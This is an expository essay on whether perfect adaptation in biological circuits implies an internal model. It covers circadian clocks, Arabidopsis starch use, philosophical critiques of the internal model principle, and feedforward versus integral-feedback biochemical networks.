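Sontag suggests that circadian clocks, the daily rhythms inside organisms, might be internal models of day and night. A clock holds more than an integrator does, because it has its own period. In the photosynthetic bacterium *Synechococcus elongatus*, the clock consists of three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. KaiC gains and loses phosphate groups in a 24-hour cycle. This cycle continues in constant light or constant darkness (Pittayakanchit, Lu and colleagues, *Biophysical clocks face a trade-off between internal and external noise resistance*, 2018), so the clock can generate a daily signal without any daily input.

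A daily rhythm in ordinary conditions would not have shown that. Some strains of a smaller relative, *Prochlorococcus marinus*, lack KaiA and appear to have only a damped "hourglass" clock, which runs down to a fixed state when the light stops changing. Under regular days and nights, both kinds of clock synchronise with the light and change state through the day, so they can be told apart only in constant conditions.

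Whether a self-sustaining or a damped clock keeps better time depends on the conditions. In a simplified model by Pittayakanchit and colleagues, 2.4 hours of darkness during the day, a crude stand-in for bad weather, shifted the self-sustaining clock by about half an hour and the damped clock by about four hours. But the damped clock kept better time when the simulated cells had few clock proteins and therefore larger chance fluctuations. *P. marinus* has an estimated 500 copies of KaiC, compared with roughly 10,000 in *S. elongatus*.

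In the theorems, only the error drives the internal model, so a cell that can generate a daily signal doesn't necessarily fit them. Light affects these clocks directly, through the cell's energy supply, and it isn't obvious which output they return to a set level. *Continuous attractor-based clocks are unreliable phase estimators* (Pittayakanchit, Lu and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, treats the clock as a device for estimating the time of day. On reliable hardware, the best estimator of the phase of a noisy sine wave has to generate a reference wave of the same frequency. This is a good reason for a cell to contain an oscillator, but it comes from estimation theory. *The self-tuned sensitivity of circadian clocks* (2019) distinguishes homeostasis, where feedback acts on the regulated quantity itself, from its own proposal, in which feedback adjusts how sensitive a clock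 is to outside signals.

In the small plant *Arabidopsis*, a clock does serve regulation. The plant stores starch by day and lives on it at night. In *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night* (2013), Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues grew plants in 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, then started the night 8, 12 or 16 hours after dawn. The plants used their starch at a rate that was nearly constant within each night but differed between nights, so that the starch almost ran out at the expected dawn. Scialdone and colleagues proposed that the plant divides its remaining starch by the time left until dawn. When they interrupted the night with several hours of light, which replenished the starch, the plants used it faster afterwards, so the rate set at dusk can change during the night.

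The clock seems to supply the time until dawn, and its prediction can be wrong. A mutant with a fast clock runs out of starch about 21 hours after dawn. Moraes, Mengin and colleagues (2022), in *The circadian clock mutant lhy cca1 elf3 paces starch mobilization to dawn*, note that normal plants run out after about 24 hours even in artificial days of 17 or 28 hours, so in a 28-hour day they starve for the last four hours of the night. Unlike an integrator, the proposed division relies on a prediction of when the environment will change. It uses the amount of starch and the hour, and needs no error signal. It is more like Conant and Ashby's cow, whose skin gives early warning of the cold, than like integral feedback.

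Biologists have not found the molecules that would represent the starch level and the time until dawn. Moraes and colleagues tested a mutant without three important genes of the clock, the obvious candidate for the source of the timing. The rhythms of the remaining clock genes were weak and mistimed, but the mutant still timed its starch use well. In 12-hour days its starch was projected to run out 25.3 to 25.8 hours after dawn, compared with 23.7 to 24.4 hours in normal plants. They suggest that the timing comes either from what is left of the clock or from a partly independent oscillator.

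A clock corrected by the plant's sugar shortage would come closer to Sontag's suggestion. *Dynamical feedback between circadian clock and sucrose availability explains adaptive response* (Feugier and Satake, 2013) presents a model in which the plant adds up its sugar shortage over 24 hours and shifts its daily rhythms in response. The model reproduced the steady use of starch and its slower use in long nights. The running total resembles an integrator's accumulated error, although it includes only shortages. However, Feugier and Satake found the right shifts with a numerical search that minimised starvation, and they did not model any chemistry that could carry out the search. Experiments show that sugars can shift the rhythms of clock genes, but Moraes and colleagues still describe most of the signals in such feedback models as unknown.

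## Whether that makes the integrator a model

For a control theorist, the toy circuit's integrator is an internal model because, after adaptation, it matches the disturbance in both law and value. Psychologists and roboticists usually expect more of a model, such as the ability to predict an action's result without taking it, yet they cite the control theorists' results. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* mentions a group of psychologists who cite Conant and Ashby's theorem as proof that the brain needs an internal model, by which they mean something that can form expectations and simulate possible futures. A paper advising robotics students cites both that theorem and the internal model principle to show that learning the best way to act entails learning a model. These arguments work only if "model" means the same thing in the cited results as in the conclusions.

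### A map that preserves structure

In control theory, one system models another if a map between their states is consistent with how both systems change over time. Starting from any environment state, we can let the environment move on and then look up the matching controller state, or look up the matching controller state first and then let the controller move on. The map preserves structure if both routes always end at the same controller state. Wonham's version also requires different environment states to match different controller states.

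For the adapted toy circuit, the map is z = w. Neither the disturbance nor the integrator changes, so both routes end at the same value and the circuit satisfies the definition. But the law adds very little here, because anything unchanging, such as a scratch on a stone, also obeys dz/dt = 0. For constant disturbances, the definition reduces to a correspondence between values, with a different z for each w.

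Such correspondences are easy to find. An AI safety researcher's critique of the principle gives the example of two clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. If both keep good time, their hands match at every moment and each clock runs by its own rule, so each is a model of the other. But nothing connects them, so breaking the Brighton clock would not affect the one in Aberystwyth.

Baltieri and colleagues point out a similar oddity in their own definition, which is more general and lets a model leave out part of what it models. If we describe two systems that don't influence each other as one larger system, each counts as a model of the whole. Baltieri and colleagues call such models trivial, because we can't infer anything about one part from the state of the other.

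The integrator does better than the clocks because if the disturbance jumps from 1 to 3, z follows it to 3. However, the definition ignores this response, since it applies only while the error is zero. Baltieri and colleagues prove that one can interpret any model of this kind as doing Bayesian filtering, which means updating beliefs about a changing hidden quantity as observations arrive. But this filtering is very simple, and the observations make no difference to it. The definition therefore leaves out the pulse of error that sets the integrator's value.

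### The spring and the rock

Thobani argues that the theorems cannot support any claim about genuine models because their definition of a model is too permissive. The argument concerns the two criteria in Wonham's abstract version, which apply while the error is zero. The controller must change state by its own rule, and its states must correspond one-to-one with the environment's.

Thobani's first example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The ground under the front wheel is the environment, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Regulation is perfect whenever the frame is not moving up or down, which happens when the ground is level. Thobani stipulates that the change in the ground's height halves at each step until it falls below 0.1, after which it becomes 0. For example, ground that starts at height 0 and rises by 1 passes through heights of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875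 before it levels out at about 1.94. Thobani also assumes that each height gives the spring a different length. The spring's length then follows a rule of its own, simply because the ground's height does, and the spring meets both criteria.

But the spring isn't a model of the ground in any ordinary sense. Its length may indicate how high the ground is now, but nobody could run the spring by itself to predict what the ground does next, because all its information comes from the ground, moment by moment. The bicycle also doesn't use the correspondence to work anything out.

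The physics of this example is doubtful. On level ground, a spring carries the same weight at any height, so a real spring would always return to the same length, and the correspondence would fail exactly when regulation was perfect. One could also exclude the spring by requiring that the environment not act on the controller while the error is zero. Thobani responds to that proposal with the example of a rock on a beach.

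Waves reach the beach at regular intervals and alternate between high and low. If the wave at time 0 is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of the sea. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Either way, the rock then stays there permanently. The rock also gives off radiation in a reliable pattern, which serves as a clock that is never in the same state twice. The rock's state therefore consists of a time and a place.

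| Time | Wave, if the first was high | Rock | Wave, if the first was low | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | 0, beach | low | 0, seabed |
| 1 | low | 1, beach | high | 1, seabed |
| 2 | high | 2, beach | low | 2, seabed |
| 3 | low | 3, beach | high | 3, seabed |

We can sort the rock's states into two groups. One contains "0, beach", "1, seabed", "2, beach" and every other state that occurs alongside a high wave, and the other contains the rest. If we record only which group the rock is in, the record alternates in step with the waves, although the sea never touches the rock after time 0. The rock therefore meets both criteria and the added requirement.

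The same recipe works for any environment that follows a fixed rule, because the environment's starting state and the time determine its present state. The recipe requires only a clock and a lasting mark that depends on the starting state. Thobani adapts it from an older dispute about computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) uses the name "simple mapping account" for the view that a physical system carries out a computation if its physical states can be grouped to correspond to the computation's states and steps. Critics object that almost anything qualifies if the groups can be chosen freely.

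Thobani argues that somebody using the rock to predict the waves would have to tell which group the rock was in without looking at the sea, and that a list of the states in each group would be infinitely long. If the waves simply alternate, though, no list is needed, because a short rule such as "if the rock is on the beach, high waves come at even times" would do. But the alternation is in that rule and not in the rock, so whoever draws up the groups has to supply the model. With a more complicated sea, that person would have to work out the sea's course from its starting state just to say which group the rock was in.

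Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions about its target, and that an agent or controller must be able to exploit the correspondence between model and target to succeed at some task.

The integrator differs from the rock in three ways. In the circuit, z is a single quantity that matches the disturbance directly, so nobody has to sort the integrator's states into groups. The integrator also responds to later changes in the disturbance, whereas only the first wave affects the rock. Finally, the circuit depends on z having the right value. If an experimenter holds z at 0 during a unit disturbance, the output settles at 0.5, and if the experimenter holds z at 1 with no disturbance, the output settles at -0.5. Moving the rock from the beach to the seabed would have no such effect, because the rock doesn't control anything. Thobani's examples show that the definition is too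 weak, but they don't show that the integrator is no better a model than the rock.

### The Watt governor

It is less clear whether the circuit uses z as a prediction of something else, as Thobani requires. Philosophers have argued over much the same question about James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. In 1995 Timothy van Gelder proposed the governor as a pattern for how minds might work without representations. Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed.

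Both philosophers accept that a representation stands in for something else and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it. They also agree that covariation is not enough for representation. The toy circuit illustrates why. Without its integrator, the output settles at exactly half the disturbance, so it covaries with the disturbance as reliably as z does. It is also common for something in a system to balance the disturbance exactly. In the same circuit, the pull -2y ends up equal and opposite to u, just as a mattress sags until it pushes up with the sleeper's full weight. The integrator is unusual only because it balances the disturbance and leaves no error.

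Bechtel therefore adds a user to the definition. A state represents something if another process uses it because of the information it carries, and if selection or design gave it that function. In the governor, the steam valve is the user. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into a form the linkage could use.

One of van Gelder's arguments against this view was that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel answered that they rely on the idea without using the word, because nobody can understand the device without seeing that the arms register the speed. Van Gelder also noted that the arms lag behind the engine, so their angle correlates properly with its speed only at equilibrium. Bechtel answered that a representation has to be capable of being wrong. Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that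 the arm angle and the engine speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship too subtle to describe as one standing for the other. Bechtel saw no reason why a state could not represent something it also helps to change.

If Bechtel is right about the governor, the case for calling the integrator a model is at least as good. The process that produces the output uses z, and z can be wrong. After a unit step, for example, z has reached only 0.26 at t = 1. Van Gelder's deepest objection is also weaker here because, although z and y determine each other, z has no effect on the disturbance it would stand for.

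The integrator and the governor would represent different things, however. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) sets out the governor's equations. When the engine is running steadily, the cosine of the arms' angle from the vertical is proportional to the load on the engine, and the square of the engine's speed is inversely proportional to that cosine. A 10 per cent heavier load therefore lowers the engine's steady speed by about 5 per cent. The governor does not adapt perfectly, and the resting angle of its arms indicates both the speed and the load. The toy circuit's output returns to 0 under any constant load, so z indicates the load alone.

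Bechtel describes a classic study of cells in the frog's retina that fire when small blobs move past. Researchers call them bug detectors rather than blob detectors because the frog responds to their firing by trying to catch a bug. By the same reasoning, what z represents depends on how the circuit uses it, and the circuit uses it to cancel the total push on the output. If part of that push comes from an internal fault, z still represents the total correctly, and it is wrong only if we take it to represent the environment.

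The bacterium fits Bechtel's condition about selection or design better than the toy circuit, which exists only on paper. Adaptation helps the cell follow gradients, so natural selection has plausibly maintained the enzymes that produce it.

### Running without the target

Thobani holds that models are only one kind of representation. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists also expect a model to be able to run while cut off from its target, which the philosopher Rick Grush calls decouplability and Gładziejewski calls detachability. Grush's example is the emulator, a device or brain circuit that learns to mimic the body. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* describes how it takes in a copy of a motor command and predicts the sensory signals that the body will produce. During a movement, these predictions can stand in for missing or delayed feedback. The emulator can still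 run on the copy when the real command is blocked from reaching the muscles, which is how Grush explains imagined movement.

We can try the same with the toy circuit by disconnecting the error from the integrator, so that dz/dt = 0. If we do this long after a unit step, z stays at 1 and keeps cancelling the disturbance. If the disturbance then jumps to 3, z is still 1 and the output settles at 1. If we disconnect the error only two time units after the step, z stays at 0.59 and the output settles at about 0.20. The integrator therefore works without its input, but only by keeping its last value. A model of a constant could hardly do anything else. An oscillator built for sine waves would keep producing new values after the error was disconnected, which looks much more like prediction, although the oscillator and the integrator have the same role in the theorems.

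The integrator differs from an emulator in two other important ways. An emulator mimics the system under control, such as the body, whereas the internal model principle concerns the source of the disturbances. An emulator also takes in a possible command and returns its likely result, so an agent can compare several commands before choosing one. The toy circuit cannot try out an action in this way, because the effect of setting z to 2 appears only when z actually becomes 2 and the output changes. The psychologists and roboticists whom Thobani criticises want a model that can compare actions, which an integrator does not provide.

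Full decoupling may be too strict a requirement for an internal model. Thobani notes that, with error feedback, any slip in regulation produces an error signal that gives the controller new information, so the controller is never fully decoupled. Thobani thinks a weaker degree of independence might be enough.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Another approach is to treat the model as part of an observer's description of the system. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg did this for the governor. They wrote down a probabilistic model of the engine "from the perspective of a governor", in which a hidden state moves towards a target angle and the observed angle is that state plus noise. They supposed that the governor acts to reduce the difference between the observed angle and the angle expected under the model. They recovered the standard equation for the engine near equilibrium by assuming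 that the hidden state settles very quickly and choosing constants to fit.

They did not conclude that the governor contains this model. The noise and the speed of settling are the observer's assumptions, and looking for them inside the machine would be a "category mistake". They also remarked that one could equally treat the engine as an agent that controls the governor.

The toy circuit allows a similar derivation. Suppose an agent expects y to be 0 and measures its prediction error as y²/2. Its action a pushes the output up, so it reduces the error by changing a at a rate of -y. Writing z for -a gives dz/dt = y, which is the integrator's equation. We can therefore interpret the integrator as reducing prediction errors, but the prediction is that the output will be 0 and is not about the disturbance. The same equation also fits the interpretation in which z is a forecast of a constant disturbance.

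Virgo and colleagues make the observer part of the definition. In their theorem, time moves in steps. The agent's state determines its action, and its next state depends on its present state and a sensor reading. The environment's state and the agent's action determine the environment's next state and the reading. An observer chooses a *good set* of combined states, each pairing an agent state with an environment state. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty collection of good combined states that the system never leaves once inside.

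The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. The agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with the agent's current state. These beliefs have to change consistently, meaning that the next belief must include every environment state that is still possible given the current belief, the agent's action and the sensor reading. It may also include other states, because the definition allows forgetting.

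Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a consistent set of beliefs of this kind, under which it always believes that its goal is met. The main step is to restate a property of the regulating set in terms of beliefs. If a combined state is in the set, the next combined state must be in it too. This is equivalent to saying that if the agent considers the environment's present state possible, it will also consider the environment's next state possible.

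An integrator that moves in whole steps shows how this works. The disturbance d is 0, 1 or 2 and never changes. The controller's state x is also 0, 1 or 2, and it pushes back with strength x. The sensor reads +1 if d is greater than x, -1 if d is smaller and 0 if they are equal. The controller adds the reading to x. If x starts at 0 and d is 2, x goes to 1, then to 2, and stays there. The table shows which values of d the controller "believes" possible under three choices of good set, using the largest regulating set for each.

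| Controller state x | Only x = d is good | An error of up to 1 is good | Any error is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |

If only an exact match is good, this interpretation makes the controller always certain of the disturbance's value and unable to learn anything. Suppose x is 0 and d is 2. The controller "believes" that d is 0, so a reading of +1 should be impossible, and the definition doesn't constrain what it believes after an impossible reading. The interpretation therefore makes sense only once the controller has adapted.

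If an error of up to 1 also counts as good, the controller's beliefs change in response to evidence. In state 1 it considers all three values possible. A reading of +1 then implies that d is 2, but the controller moves to state 2, where it believes only that d is 1 or 2, so it keeps only part of the information in the reading. If every error counts as good, the controller never believes anything definite. The mechanism is the same in all three cases, which differ only in which errors the observer counts as good.

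The definition also does not distinguish the integrator from a much worse controller. Suppose a controller has the same three states but does not use its sensor, so x never changes. It succeeds only if x starts at the right value, but the definition requires only that some suitable starting state exists. The controller therefore counts as a good regulator, and the beliefs attributed to it are exactly those in the table. The definition leaves out the integrator's main advantage, which is that it reaches the right value from any starting point.

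Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models their theorem attributes are trivial, such as that of a doorstop, which regulates a door merely by existing. The doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set, never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, with attributed beliefs that would follow the progress of the case. Virgo and colleagues argue that any theorem of the form "every good regulator has a model" has to cover both. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that engineers should always begin by building a model. They also hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, even though the observer chooses the interpretation. The integrator falls between the doorstop and the detective because its attributed beliefs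 can differ from state to state, but how much they change depends on the good set.

### A verdict for each definition

| Definition of a model | Does the integrator qualify? | What else qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| A structure-preserving map | Yes, once the error is zero | Two unconnected clocks, Thobani's rock |
| A state that covaries with the environment | Yes, after a delay, though only with the total load | The output of the circuit without its integrator |
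| A stand-in that runs while cut off | Only for constants, by keeping its last value | An oscillator, an emulator |
| A representation that the system uses to predict | It is a representation in Bechtel's sense, but its only prediction is "no change" | An emulator, which can also predict the results of actions |
| An interpretation that an observer can apply | Yes, but the beliefs depend on the observer's choice of goal | A doorstop, a controller that ignores its sensor |

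The test of use is the most informative of these because it separates the integrator from the clocks, the rock and the doorstop. The integrator's state is, by that test, a stored estimate of the load that the circuit uses to cancel the load. Calling the state a model adds only that the circuit treats the load as constant. A biologist who infers an internal model from perfect adaptation to step changes should therefore look for a memory that changes in response to errors and acts back on the output. The inference gives no reason to think that the cell can foresee a change in its surroundings or compare one action with another.

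## How much physical structure the function fixes

This memory need not be a part of the cell that a biologist could isolate, because Sontag's theorem guarantees an integrator only after a change of coordinates. A circuit with no physical feedback can still contain integral feedback in the new coordinates.

### A feedforward circuit with a hidden integrator

Consider this circuit, in which y is again the output and u the disturbance:

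dx/dt = u - x

dy/dt = u - x - y

The disturbance u raises both x and y, and x lowers y. This is an *incoherent feedforward circuit*, in which the input drives the output by two paths of opposite sign that cancel at steady state. After a step in u, y rises at once because u acts on it directly. x rises more slowly, and when it reaches the level of u, it cancels the effect of u on y, so y returns to 0. The circuit has no feedback, because y does not appear in the equation for x.

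Now let z = x - y. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dz/dt = (u - x) - (u - x - y) = y

Putting z + y in place of x in the second equation gives

dy/dt = u - z - 2y

These are exactly the toy circuit's equations. The difference between x and y accumulates the error and acts back on the output, although neither x nor y does so alone. After a unit step, the variables take these values:

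| Time | x | y | z = x - y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

The columns for y and z match those for the toy circuit. Both circuits have the transfer function s/(s + 1)², so they also respond identically to any other pattern of u. An experimenter who can only vary u and record y can never tell them apart, however long or precise the recording. Iglesias (2013), in *Systems Biology*, makes a similar point about a more realistic feedforward network of three enzymes. The network adapts perfectly with no apparent feedback, but a change of coordinates puts its equations in the form of integral feedback.

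### Experiments that tell the circuits apart

To distinguish the circuits, the experimenter has to interfere with something other than u. Suppose the experimenter adds a constant d to the production of y. In the feedforward circuit, x still goes to u, because x does not respond to y, and the output settles at d. In a circuit with a physical integrator, d acts like the internal fault considered earlier, and the output returns to 0.

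This does not contradict the equivalence. With the extra production, the feedforward circuit's equations in the new coordinates are

dy/dt = u + d - z - 2y

dz/dt = y - d

Since z is calculated from y, anything that changes the production of y also changes the rate of z. Extra production of y therefore corrupts the integrator's input, an error that integral feedback cannot correct.

The two circuits also respond differently to a change in the strength of the second path. If x lowers y with a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the feedforward circuit's output settles at 0.1u. In the new coordinates, the integrator becomes leaky, with dz/dt = 0.9y - 0.1z. If the physical integrator's effect on y falls to 0.9, z rises to u/0.9 and the output still returns to 0.

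A gentler experiment leaves the circuit intact and adds one unit of y all at once, with u held at 0. In the feedforward circuit, the excess decays as e^(-t). In the feedback circuit, the integrator accumulates the excess and then pushes the output below 0. The output follows (1 - t)e^(-t), which crosses 0 at t = 1 and reaches a minimum of -0.14 at t = 2. This undershoot shows that something in the circuit responds to y.

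### What input-output behaviour determines

Realization theory studies which internal equations can produce a given input-output behaviour. A linear system is *minimal* if no linear system with fewer variables has the same transfer function. The theory's central result for linear systems, which Rudolf Kalman established in the early 1960s, is that any two minimal systems with the same transfer function differ only by a linear change of coordinates. Input-output behaviour therefore fixes the number of variables in a minimal system and the properties that a change of coordinates preserves, such as how fast disturbances die away, but not which variables act on which.

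For s/(s + 1)², a minimal system has two variables. If the output y is one of them, the other can be any combination of x and y that includes some x. Choosing w = x + y, for example, gives a third circuit:

dw/dt = 2u - 2w + y

dy/dt = u - w

Here u acts on y both directly and through w, as in a feedforward circuit, but y also acts on w. The response to u is the same as before. The circuits differ in the error that remains after each of the two lasting changes:

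| Second physical variable | Constant d added to the production of y | Second variable's effect on y cut to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x (feedforward only) | d | 0.1u |
| w (feedforward and feedback) | 2d | 0.22u |
| z (feedback only) | 0 | 0 |

More generally, if the second variable is x + βy, adding d leaves an error of (1 + β)d. Adaptation to u is possible for any value of β. If the output must also return to 0 when its production changes, β must be -1. The second physical variable must then be the integrator or a multiple of it, so the integrator is a physical part of the system rather than just a coordinate used to describe it.

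Even then, the function does not fix the multiple, which can be negative. One cell might have a molecule that suppresses the output and accumulates when the output is too high, while another might have a molecule that promotes the output and runs down when it is too high. A biologist would call the first molecule a repressor and the second an activator, but the two circuits respond identically to u and to d.

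Kalman's result also leaves open what else a non-minimal system contains. A fluorescent protein that glows in proportion to y but affects nothing else has no influence on the input-output behaviour. Neither does a component that follows dr/dt = r + u and acts on nothing, although it grows without limit and is therefore ruled out by Sontag's boundedness condition. The earlier circuit with two integrators is not minimal either, because u cannot change the difference between them, and it has the same input-output behaviour as a circuit with one. Cells contain thousands of proteins, and there is no reason to expect a cell to be minimal for any one of its functions.

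### Cancellation without fine tuning

The linear feedforward circuit adapts only because two weights match exactly, so one might conclude that feedforward circuits are always fragile. A small change removes much of this weakness. Let x remove y in proportion to how much y there is, as an enzyme would:

dx/dt = u - x

dy/dt = u - xy

For any constant u above 0, x settles at u and y at 1, so 1 is now the set point. The same difference, z = x - y, again provides an integrator:

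dz/dt = x(y - 1)

Its rate of change is the error multiplied by x, so it is constant only when y = 1. It can then hold any of a range of values.

If x removes y at 0.9 times the original rate, y settles at 1.11 for every u, so the circuit still adapts perfectly to steps in u, but around a different set point. The cancellation still holds because y rises until the weaker removal again matches production. If a constant 0.1 is instead added to the production of y, the circuit no longer adapts perfectly, because y settles at 1 + 0.1/u, which is 1.1 when u = 1 and 1.05 when u = 2.

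Returning to the earlier output level after a step change in input is a weaker requirement than holding a level that the rest of the cell cannot shift. The resting output depends on four rate constants in Iglesias's feedforward network, but on only two in the feedback network Iglesias compares it with. Changing any of these constants moves the set point, even though both networks still adapt to their input.

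### A search through all three-enzyme circuits

*Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation* (Ma, Trusina and colleagues, 2009) examined every possible wiring of three enzymes to find out which circuits can adapt. Enzyme A receives the input, C provides the output and B can play any role. Each enzyme can activate, inhibit or have no effect on each of the three, including itself, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 wirings. The input can reach the output in 16,038 of them.

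Ma and colleagues simulated each of these wirings with 10,000 random sets of rate constants. They raised the input by 20 per cent and counted a circuit as adapting if its output first changed by more than 20 per cent and then settled within 2 per cent of its old level. Only about 0.01 per cent of the 160 million simulated circuits passed. They called a wiring robust if it passed with more than 10 of its 10,000 sets, and 395 wirings did.

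All 395 contain at least one of two basic arrangements. In 166 of them adaptation depends on a negative feedback loop through B, which serves as a "buffer". When the enzymes that switch B on and off are saturated, meaning that they have more B to work on than they can handle, their rates do not depend on how much B there is. The equation for B then becomes

dB/dt = k(C - C*)

where C* is the set point, so B integrates the error. The other 229 depend on an incoherent feedforward circuit, in which B settles in proportion to A and cancels its effect on C. Ma and colleagues describe this mechanism as anticipating the output from a direct reading of the input instead of monitoring the output. That is why adding d to the production of y is such an effective test: a circuit that reads only u has no information about d.

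Knowing that a three-enzyme circuit adapts strongly restricts the possibilities, from 16,038 wirings to 395 and from many conceivable mechanisms to two. But it does not identify which of the 395 wirings the circuit has, and the wiring alone does not determine how the circuit works. In one example, adding a single link moves a circuit from the feedback class to the feedforward class, and an enzyme that had to be saturated must then work far below saturation. In some feedback circuits, B also activates itself, and the integrator is then the logarithm of B.

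Ma and colleagues note that François and Siggia's 2008 simulations, which evolved gene networks from random starting points, also produced these two classes. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* describes a statistical search that strongly favours simple networks. The search still recovered 31 of the 395 wirings, again from both classes, so the preference for simplicity did not reduce the candidates to one.

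Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009), in *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*, point out that Ma and colleagues' simulations covered less than 4 per cent of the possible parameter range. The mathematical analysis supporting the result considered small changes near a steady state, so it might miss what nonlinear circuits do further away. The model also kept the total amount of each enzyme constant, which is reasonable for fast signalling but not for circuits that work by making new proteins.

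The search is also a poor guide to how often cells use each design. The feedforward circuits performed better in the simulations, yet Ma and colleagues knew of no clear case of a living system that adapts well this way. They suggested that real enzymes often respond more steeply than those in the model, which helps the feedback circuits reach saturation but disrupts the proportionality that the feedforward circuits need. In 2013, however, Iglesias described the incoherent feedforward circuit as a widely accepted model of sensory adaptation in eukaryotic cells.

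### Two kinds of module in networks of any size

Exhaustive searches soon become impossible as networks grow. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, used algebra instead and again found two mechanisms. A general linear circuit with two variables shows where the two come from:

dv/dt = au + pv + qy

dy/dt = cu + mv + fy

At rest, the output is proportional to (am - cp)u. The product am describes the route from u to y through v. The product cp combines the direct route with p, the effect of v on its own rate. For the output to return to 0, the two products must be equal. Both can be 0, as in the toy feedback circuit, where u does not act on v and v does not decay. They can also be equal but nonzero, as in the feedforward circuit, where both are -1. The circuit with w belongs with the feedforward circuit despite its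 feedback loop, because both of its products are -2.

For a larger network, the corresponding expression is a determinant with many terms. Araujo and Liotta proved that these terms divide into groups, each of which vanishes in one of the two ways. Each group corresponds to a module of the network. An *opposer* module contains a feedback loop with at least one node (a molecule or other component) whose rate does not depend on its own level at steady state. A *balancer* module contains parallel routes whose effects cancel. Every network that adapts robustly is a combination of these modules, and Araujo and Liotta associate the two kinds with different types of integral control.

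The classification does not determine how many modules a network has, how large each is or what is embedded in them. Even combined with the full wiring, it may not determine the mechanism. Araujo and Liotta describe a twelve-node network that can adapt in two ways. If node 6 has the special kinetics of an opposer, the network consists of an opposer module followed by a balancer module. If node 7 has them instead, the whole network is a single opposer module. Finding the integrator therefore requires measuring the kinetics as well as mapping the connections.

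Knowing where a disturbance enters can be more informative. If u acts only on y in the two-variable circuit, then a = 0, so am = 0 and cp must also be 0. Since c is nonzero, p must be 0, which makes v an integrator. Araujo and Liotta prove more generally that if the same node receives the input and provides the output, balancing is impossible and the network must use an opposer. The constant d acted directly on the output, so the circuit needed a physical integrator to adapt to d as well.

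### Integrators made of molecules

The nodes in these diagrams can stand for whole groups of reactions, and chemistry adds further restrictions. In the linear feedforward circuit, for instance, x lowers y even when y is zero. This is possible if y is a deviation from a set point, but a concentration cannot fall below zero. Araujo and Liotta (2023) therefore analysed individual reactions in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*. They assumed *mass-action* kinetics, in which a reaction's rate is proportional to the product of its reactants' concentrations.

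Their first example is *antithetic integral control*, an arrangement of two proteins that regulate a third. The cell makes protein X₁ at a rate proportional to the regulated protein R, and protein X₂ at a constant rate. X₁ and X₂ bind tightly and put each other out of action:

dX₁/dt = k₁R - k₂X₁X₂

dX₂/dt = k₃ - k₂X₁X₂

Neither protein integrates the error. But each binding event removes one molecule of both, so it leaves their difference unchanged, and

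d(X₁ - X₂)/dt = k₁R - k₃

The difference is constant only when R = k₃/k₁. This integrator is physical in the sense that a biologist could measure both proteins and take the difference, but no single molecule stores the accumulated error.

Araujo and Liotta then let another protein, X₃, increase the production of X₂. R now adapts only if something else regulates X₃. They restore adaptation by adding a controller that holds X₃ at a fixed level, provided that one of the controller's own proteins does not disappear. The network now has two integrators, one for X₃ and one for R. Araujo and Liotta show that any adapting mass-action network can be decomposed into simpler integral controllers like these, each with its own internal model. They accept that in principle some nonlinear change of coordinates should combine these internal models into the single one of the standard theory. The number of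 integrators in a cell therefore depends partly on how one describes the cell.

Hirono, Gupta and Khammash (2023), in *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, object that such local integrators cannot generally be combined into the overall integrators that the standard principle requires. They also doubt the assumption of mass action, because the inside of a cell is crowded and divided into compartments. They instead ask which networks adapt whatever the rate laws are, and report that many networks that adapt under mass action do not meet this stricter requirement.

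They also study a stronger form of adaptation, in which the resting level of the output depends on the parameters of only two reactions and no change to any other parameter can shift it. They prove that a stable network has this property if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Some weighted sum of the concentrations is unaffected by every reaction except those two, which change it in opposite directions.
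- The ratio of the two reactions' rates depends only on the output and on those reactions' own parameters.

The weighted sum is then an integrator. In the antithetic example, the two reactions produce X₁ and X₂, and the weighted sum is X₂ - X₁. The weights are unique, except that quantities the network conserves can be added to the sum. Sontag's theorem allows the integrator to be almost any function of the system's variables, whereas this stronger requirement on the output fixes it as one particular count of molecules.

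The conditions do not specify how the integrator feeds back on the output. X₂ might promote the production of R, or X₁ might speed up the breakdown of R. Hirono and colleagues note that these reactions can take any form as long as the whole network is stable.

For adaptation that does not depend on the rate laws, counting can replace the search for an integrator. The count applies to any part of the network that includes every reaction in which its own molecules are reactants. It equals the number of reactions in the part, minus the number of molecular species, minus the number of independent cycles (sets of reactions that together leave every concentration unchanged), plus the number of independent conserved quantities that involve the part. If the result is 0, changes to parameters inside the part cannot affect resting concentrations outside it.

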